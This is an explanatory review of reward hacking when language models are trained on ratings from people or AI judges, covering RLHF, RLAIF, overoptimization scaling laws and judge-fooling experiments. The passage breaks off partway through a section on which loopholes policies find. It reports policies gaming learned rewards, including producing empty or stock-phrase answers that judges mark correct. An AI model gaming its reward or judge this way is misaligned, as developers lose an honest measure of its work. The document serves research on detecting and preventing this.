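# Reward hacking when AI systems rate each other, and whether human judgement prevents it

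## Training a model on ratings from people or from other models

Reward hacking happens when a system that learns from a score finds ways to raise the score without doing its work any better. People do it too. Suppose a delivery company pays its couriers for every parcel marked as delivered in its tracking app. For a while the records are accurate. Then a few couriers discover that they can press "delivered" while the parcel is still in the van. Recorded deliveries rise even though fewer parcels arrive, and the manager, who sees only the records, has no reason to worry.

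Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text. Developers then adjust them so that answers with high scores become more likely. At first the scores came from people, or from a second model trained to predict people's choices. Increasingly they come from other language models, and sometimes from the model being trained. A model can then learn to produce answers that score well without being better, and a rater that misses the same errors will not detect this. Whether human judgement can prevent this depends a good deal on where in training it is used.

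### One round of training on human preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a full round of it, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting version of the policy, the usual name for the model whose answers are scored.

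The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the data already contained a fair amount of disagreement.

Nobody can pay contractors to read every answer a policy writes during training. The researchers therefore fitted a reward model to the comparisons, using about 33,000 prompts. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of contests between pairs, connects these numbers to the contractors' choices. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

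$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one.

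A reward model predicts which answer a rater would pick. Lambert (2025) points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (last revised November 2026) that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself and does not mean "correct". Correctness affects the score only as far as the raters could recognise it.

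In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm (in OpenAI's case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy towards the ones that scored well. This step uses no new human labels at all. It does include a brake. The quantity that the policy learns to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

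where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting version. If the current policy is 20 times as likely as the starting version to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3.0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that earned a reward of 2.0 counts as only 1.7. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and hence the name KL penalty.

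*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a policy as it moves away from its starting point. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. However, the penalty depends only on distance, so it penalises a trick that fools the reward model no more than a real improvement equally far from the starting point.

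### Other ways of using the same ratings

Later experiments often replace the last step with a simpler method, such as best-of-N selection. The system draws N answers to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. With a larger N, the choice of answer depends more on the score, including its errors.

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) doesn't use a separate reward model. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective has a known formula, which can be rearranged to write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when the two answers in a pair are compared. Training can then apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the policy, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

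*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. It does not need the extra model that PPO uses to estimate the expected score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same objective, including the KL penalty.

All of these work in the same way whether the ratings come from a person, a model or an answer key.

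### Replacing the human rater with a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that an AI system does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. It then matters how closely the two probabilities agree and how training acts on their differences.

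Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, named the method and ran its first large trial in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles in plain English. The policy, which had already criticised and rewritten some of its own harmful answers, wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts that invited harmful behaviour. A second model read each pair with one principle, drawn at random, and judged which reply was less harmful. The probabilities it gave the two replies became the label. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, and the team trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons.

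Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and rated the new one as more harmless than a model trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one, whereas the older human labels used to train the other model probably rewarded evasion, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

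Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison a year later in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the same small model twice, once on human preference labels and once on labels from a much larger model of the same family, and had people judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to favour longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the 71% and 73% fell to 59% and 61%. In a test of harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of replies from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels.

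For summaries, the reward model fitted to AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than the one fitted to human labels (74% against 79%), yet the policies trained with them performed about equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reflect how useful a reward model will be in training. They also trained under fairly mild conditions. They kept a KL penalty and chose each final policy from four saved versions, using a language model's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen examples. A policy that had visibly gone wrong would probably not have been chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI labels can work, but it reveals little about what happens under longer or harder training.

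### Four arrangements

Developers now connect AI raters to policies in four main ways, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

The oldest method fits a reward model to AI labels. Constitutional AI used it, as did Lee and colleagues' main experiment. The AI labeller finishes its work before the policy's training begins, so developers can use a large one. The drawback is that the reward model learned from the early policy's answers, and the policy's answers become less like those early ones as training continues.

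A fixed AI judge can score answers directly during training, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried this. They prompted a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the answer scored 7.5. With a judge of the same size in both cases, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those produced using a reward model 60% of the time. Many developers also give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for the task. In *ActReview* (2026), a project that trains a model to write peer reviews, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 writes a rubric for each case before training, and the rubric then stays fixed. A fixed judge does not need retraining to keep up with the policy, but its mistakes also stay the same, so the policy has all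 of training to find them.

A model can also judge itself. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about audio, a copy of the policy compares several of the policy's lines of reasoning in pairs, and each line's reward is its average result. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy grades its own answers to medical questions against rubrics. The judging copy can stay fixed or change during training. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same saved model as the starting policy and the judge, and people preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time. Their judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. If the judge instead uses the policy's current weights, each training step changes how the model judges answers as well as how it writes them.

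Lastly, developers can update a separate judge alongside the policy. The result depends on what the judge learns from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a version in which developers collect preference labels on the current policy's answers (on-policy labels) each round and refit the reward model to them. If people supply those labels, the judge gets outside information every round. It gets none if it learns only from its own verdicts or those of a closely related model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, warn that in that case the policy and judge can converge on shared blind spots.

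### The loop, and where people can enter it

All four arrangements use the same loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the updated policy answers the next batch. After a few thousand rounds, the judge is scoring answers that its own earlier scores have shaped, and the policy has had thousands of chances to be rewarded for exploiting any quirk in the scoring. If the judge is also being trained, the policy's answers become part of its training data.

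People can write principles or rubrics before the training loop starts. Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. People can supply labels, either once at the beginning or repeatedly as the policy changes, and provide reference answers to compare with the policy's answers. They can also audit the policy by reading a sample of its outputs and changing the set-up if something looks wrong.

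These safeguards catch different problems. A judge must still apply a written principle to each answer, and a confident tone can mislead the judge even when it has the whole constitution. Labels help against a new trick only if people label answers that contain it. An audit examines current answers but changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Where a reference answer exists, it leaves less to the judge's opinion. If a program can check the answer, by matching it to a known one or running a test, the reward is called verifiable. *AudioRSI* uses such a check on the final answer and adds the self-critique to distinguish between lines of reasoning that the check alone would treat as equal.

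An anchor is a source of judgement that does not depend on what the AI judge thinks of the answer, such as a known answer or a person's own assessment. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) illustrates the need for one. Its model writes its own rubric and then writes an answer to meet it. The developers saw the risk that the model would set itself a few trivial criteria and meet them all, so they also score the answer against a "golden" rubric from an outside dataset. That rubric could itself have come from another language model, which would make it a weaker anchor than one written by an expert.

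### Why developers use AI ratings

The most obvious reason to use ratings from models is that they are cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Lambert's figures for 2026 are less than $0.01 from a model and $1 or more from a person, sometimes above $10. At Lambert's rates, the harmlessness comparisons for Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* saves more by having the policy rate itself, which removes the need for a separate reward model.

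Bai and colleagues also wanted to change the training objective quickly, without waiting for people to label everything again. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an explanation of the method for a general audience, adds that reviewing even some of a model's output takes time and resources that many researchers lack.

More recently, the length of the work has become another reason to use models as raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, writing for a team at Google DeepMind, note that a language model working as an agent can produce millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one attempt at a task. No person can read that quickly enough to supply a training score. Much of what developers want is also hard to check with a program, which can test whether code runs but has a harder time telling whether the next engineer will be able to maintain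 it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply the rewards for training future ones, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, and AI preference data the reverse. This is a drawback of cheap AI labels for training, because random disagreement among raters tends to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, while a consistent bias does not. Lee and colleagues measured one such bias by showing their AI labellers each pair of summaries twice, in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Averaging the two verdicts corrects for this bias, but not for biases that nobody has thought to look for. Lambert expects most large training operations to bring back human feedback eventually, and reports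 that companies regard their human data as a serious competitive advantage.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, like the tracking app in the couriers' case. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" when training shifts a policy towards answers that maximise the proxy but achieve less of what the developers wanted. It is convenient to use the term more loosely, to include tricks that leave true quality unchanged. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

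Mild cases of reward hacking appeared in the earliest RLAIF work. Lee and colleagues noticed that their policies, whether trained on human or AI labels, often ended summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward models scored these higher. They used a program to remove the extra symbols before evaluators saw the text. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their model overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance to most replies to hostile prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Readers could easily see the problem in those answers, but a false proof or a confident wrong diagnosis is much harder to spot.

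Researchers measure reward hacking by comparing the proxy reward with a more trusted score, called the gold reward. If the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy is over-optimised. Ideally people would supply the gold reward, but experiments need so many judgements that a larger model often does it instead. In Wolf and colleagues' study, a reward model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stood in for human labellers, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In experiments of this design, an error that the gold and proxy models share will not show up in either score.

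## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against a learned reward

Training against a learned reward usually improves a policy at first, but if it continues long enough, the policy becomes over-optimised. This is partly because selecting high-scoring answers also selects answers the reward model has overrated. The more damaging cause is that training changes what the policy writes, until the reward model is scoring kinds of answer it was not trained on.

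### Why the score stops tracking quality

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers of equal quality, and the reward model scores each with a small random error. The top-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

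Random errors like these waste effort but do not make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected gold reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

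If quality and noise vary equally, a proxy score of 2 corresponds to an expected gold reward of 1, and a proxy score of 4 to an expected gold reward of 2. The expected gain in gold reward is half the gain in proxy score, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

The gold reward falls only if the errors get worse as training continues. Suppose, for example, that the answers in the reward model's training data ran from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write 800-word answers, because the data had no comparisons in which a padded answer was rated worse. Wang and colleagues describe this as optimisation pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, which is usually called distribution shift. Gao and colleagues expect that it explains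 most of the decline in their experiments, although they did not test this separately.

*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from over-fitting. An over-fitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what the developers wanted. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

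A more carefully designed proxy would help, but it would have to meet a very strict condition to remove the risk. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. They proved that when any policy is possible, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. This worst-case result shows that any other proxy can be raised in a way that lowers the true reward, but not that training will find that way.

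### The experiment with a gold and a proxy reward model

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the rise and fall of the gold reward using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher score in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

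They wrote the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's reward set to zero, the formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to distribution shift.

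The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This gives $d = a/2b$ and a gold reward of $a^2/4b$. The whole gain is gone at $d = a/b$, twice as far out. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The peak is then a gold reward of 1 at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the example can be written in terms of the number of answers drawn for each prompt:

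| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the first ten answers bring most of the gain, and the peak is so flat that drawing 1,000 answers instead of 150 does little harm. Losing the entire gain would take about 24 million answers per prompt, far more than anyone is likely to draw.

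Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the policy the last one produced. The slope of its curve is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7, and falls back to its starting value when $d$ reaches 7.4. The formula is unreliable very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

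People disagree about where on such a curve reward hacking begins. Khalaf and colleagues put it at the peak. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some base policy, and count a policy as hacking only if it gets less true reward than that base policy. In the best-of-N example, true reward does not fall below the base policy's until $d$ passes 4, so a policy can lose most of its improvement without counting as reward hacking under their definition.

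Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment with N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well.

They also found that larger reward models made the policy better and delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew. More labelled comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

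Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A comparison of only two sizes is limited evidence. The researchers also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

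Gao and colleagues' most awkward result for developers is that a stronger KL penalty, the standard restraint on training, made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without leading to a better one. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy reward was higher with it. These runs do not support Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

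### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 supplied the gold judgement by comparing the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

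Performance improved and then declined as the policies moved further from their starting point. With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest was less affected, particularly with IPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, so the policies must have been exploiting more than the bias towards long summaries.

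The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore confirms the hump but does not settle which formula describes it.

The cause may differ somewhat from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, and the data contain a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the first two equal probability. That could be 50% each, or almost zero each, with the policy choosing the unrated answer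 nearly every time. Both policies have the same loss, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

In a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the preference pair fell. DPO with a fixed dataset has no step that scores new answers, whereas a separate reward model can give them low scores.

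### How much more labels help

More human labels are the obvious remedy for a poor reward model. Gao and colleagues found that they helped but could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

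$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning starts from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Each comparison involves two answers, so $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, of which only some fraction $p$ is relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those. Separately, a policy that moves by a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The improvement therefore cannot exceed

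$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can bring a policy within a constant factor of this limit.

If $K$ is smaller than $\log(pM)$, the policy has not yet used all the information in the labels and can move further. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further adds only the risk of over-optimisation, and the developers need more labels. They should let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, which for best-of-N means that ten times as many comparisons justify drawing roughly ten times as many answers.

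To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by the gold model. They then used each proxy to select from 8,192 answers by the starting policy to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any N.

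For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was too close to tell which fitted better. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The researchers also tried noisy labels by having the gold model choose at random, with probabilities that depended on how close the two scores were. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The improvement still grew very slowly with $M$, although the formula fitted a little less well.

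According to this formula, adding comparisons has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as many comparisons give about 40% more improvement. At $1 per human comparison, the cost would rise from $600 to $300,000. Doubling the improvement available from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. These figures leave out a constant that appears in the curves fitted to the experiment, so the measured percentages can differ.

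Some of the apparent benefit of more labels may have come from more varied prompts, because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. They also used the gold reward to choose N, which a developer without one could not do. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and never trained a new one, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences for future work.

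The formula also assumes that the comparisons are collected in one batch, without regard to how the policy will change during training. The section "Adding fresh human labels during training" covers a different approach, repeatedly labelling the current policy's answers.

### Judges that write out their verdicts

All these reward models output a number, but an AI judge can write its verdict in words, often after reasoning about the two answers, and this usually makes it more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate judge of this kind usually did not train a better policy.

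The researchers chose creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with readers' votes indicating which story was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled more pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one.

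At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with Elo, the system used in chess. The average gap was 126 points, which means the gold judge would prefer the better policy's story about 67% of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the gap was clearly above zero given the uncertainty in the ratings.

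A clear example of over-optimisation comes from a run in which the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge would have preferred the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time.

More training also made a reasoning judge more accurate without making it better for training a policy. A judge saved after 250 training steps agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time, and one saved after 300 steps agreed 82.3% of the time, but the 250-step judge trained the better policy. Lee and colleagues' results for summaries were similar. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges learned arguments that work on human-written stories but fail on the policy's stories, though they did not test this.

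Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judges were already larger than the policy. Among the judges that gave only a verdict, the 14-billion-parameter one trained the best 4-billion-parameter policy. Size helped less consistently among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion one. Larger policies peaked sooner when a reasoning judge trained them. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they measured KL divergence instead of training steps, so the two results may be compatible.

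The "scaling laws" in the title of Raychev and colleagues' paper describe the data, and the researchers do not offer them as a way to predict new results. For judges that gave only a verdict, each doubling of the policy's size was associated with about 176 more Elo points, and each doubling of the judge's size with 136. For reasoning judges, the figures were 119 and 116. The formula behind these numbers has six coefficients fitted to only 16 data points, each from a single training run.

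The comparison between the two kinds of judge also has weaknesses. The researchers used a different training method for each, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The gold judge gave only a verdict and came from the same model family as all the others, which could have favoured the verdict-only judges. A different, much larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies and preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split.

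### Finding the peak

A developer would like to stop training when the true reward peaks, but the proxy reward keeps rising there and doesn't reveal the peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and some related ways of selecting answers, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection becomes stronger or changes direction exactly once. This makes the peak simpler to find, because the true reward cannot rise and fall repeatedly. They call reward hacking "inevitable", which is stronger than their theorem, because the theorem allows the true reward to rise steadily.

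Their method, HedgeTune, finds the turning point by converting each proxy score into a percentile $u$, where 1 is the highest. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at that percentile, the best value of N satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

This is the point where drawing slightly more answers doesn't change the true reward. In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of its scores. From around 50 answers per prompt, adjusting how strongly the system favoured high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer.

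However, the method needs $r(u)$, which comes from gold scores. A single sample is enough, which is far less work than collecting gold scores throughout training. Gao and colleagues' formulas also need gold scores, because somebody has to measure gold rewards before fitting $a$ and $b$.

*EvalStop* (2026) also uses outside information, in a rule that stops a training run when its scores on separate evaluations get worse. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged involved reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping every run at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss levelled off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or missed many more of the bad ones. EvalStop's rule has not yet been tested on real training runs.

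Lambert describes a check that uses only the original preference data. Researchers split the data in half and train a reward model on each half. They then train a policy against one reward model and test it with the other. In an experiment from 2022, improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can catch a policy exploiting the peculiarities of one reward model, but it will miss any mistake that both reward models learned. They are likely to share many mistakes because they learned from the same kind of data. The section "Whether several AI judges can correct one another" covers larger groups of reward models.

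### When the gold reward is wrong too

The gold reward in these experiments was always a model's judgement, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows why this matters. They gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to select from its answers. From 10 answers, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of -0.34. From 30,000, it selected one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the sponge's.

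Raychev and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In one setting where the verdict-only judge did better, 94% of the stories from its policy's best stage began with the same line. The gold judge, which saw two stories at a time, still rated this policy highly, though a person who read twenty of the stories in a row would notice the repetition.

Gao and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work to be that it measures the difference between the proxy and the gold model, but not the difference between the gold model and what people actually want. When the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the measured peak in performance comes after the real one, so a developer who stops at the measured peak may already have made the policy worse.

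## How a model learns to exploit a fixed AI judge

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge's mistakes without understanding them. In some experiments, the policy ended up writing empty answers. In others, it wrote answers that looked right but contained arithmetic errors.

### Empty answers

A policy can learn to fool a judge even when the judge has the correct answer to compare with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this happened. The judge, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only stock phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge marked them correct.

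The researchers then gave ten such answers to a range of judges, on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. Some answers were introductory phrases, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The test needed no gold judge, because an answer with no content cannot be right. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
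|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues marked 500 normal answers themselves, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with their marks nearly as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Normal answers almost never consist of a lone colon, so a test on them doesn't show how the judge would mark one that does.

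Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It cut the larger Qwen model's average rate from 67% to 51% but raised the smaller one's from 13% to 40%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on school arithmetic, where the larger model's rate fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps a judge that can see the question solves it and then approves its own solution, though the experiment does not establish this. On open-ended questions, which a judge often needs to see, hiding the question reduced the rate only from 62% to 50%.

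### Which loophole a policy finds first

A judge may accept a dozen kinds of empty answer, but training can reinforce only the ones that the policy happens to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict a policy's first exploit before training starts. They multiply the share $p$ of the starting policy's answers that follow some pattern by the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) on that pattern. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call the pattern's exposure, is

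$$256 \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

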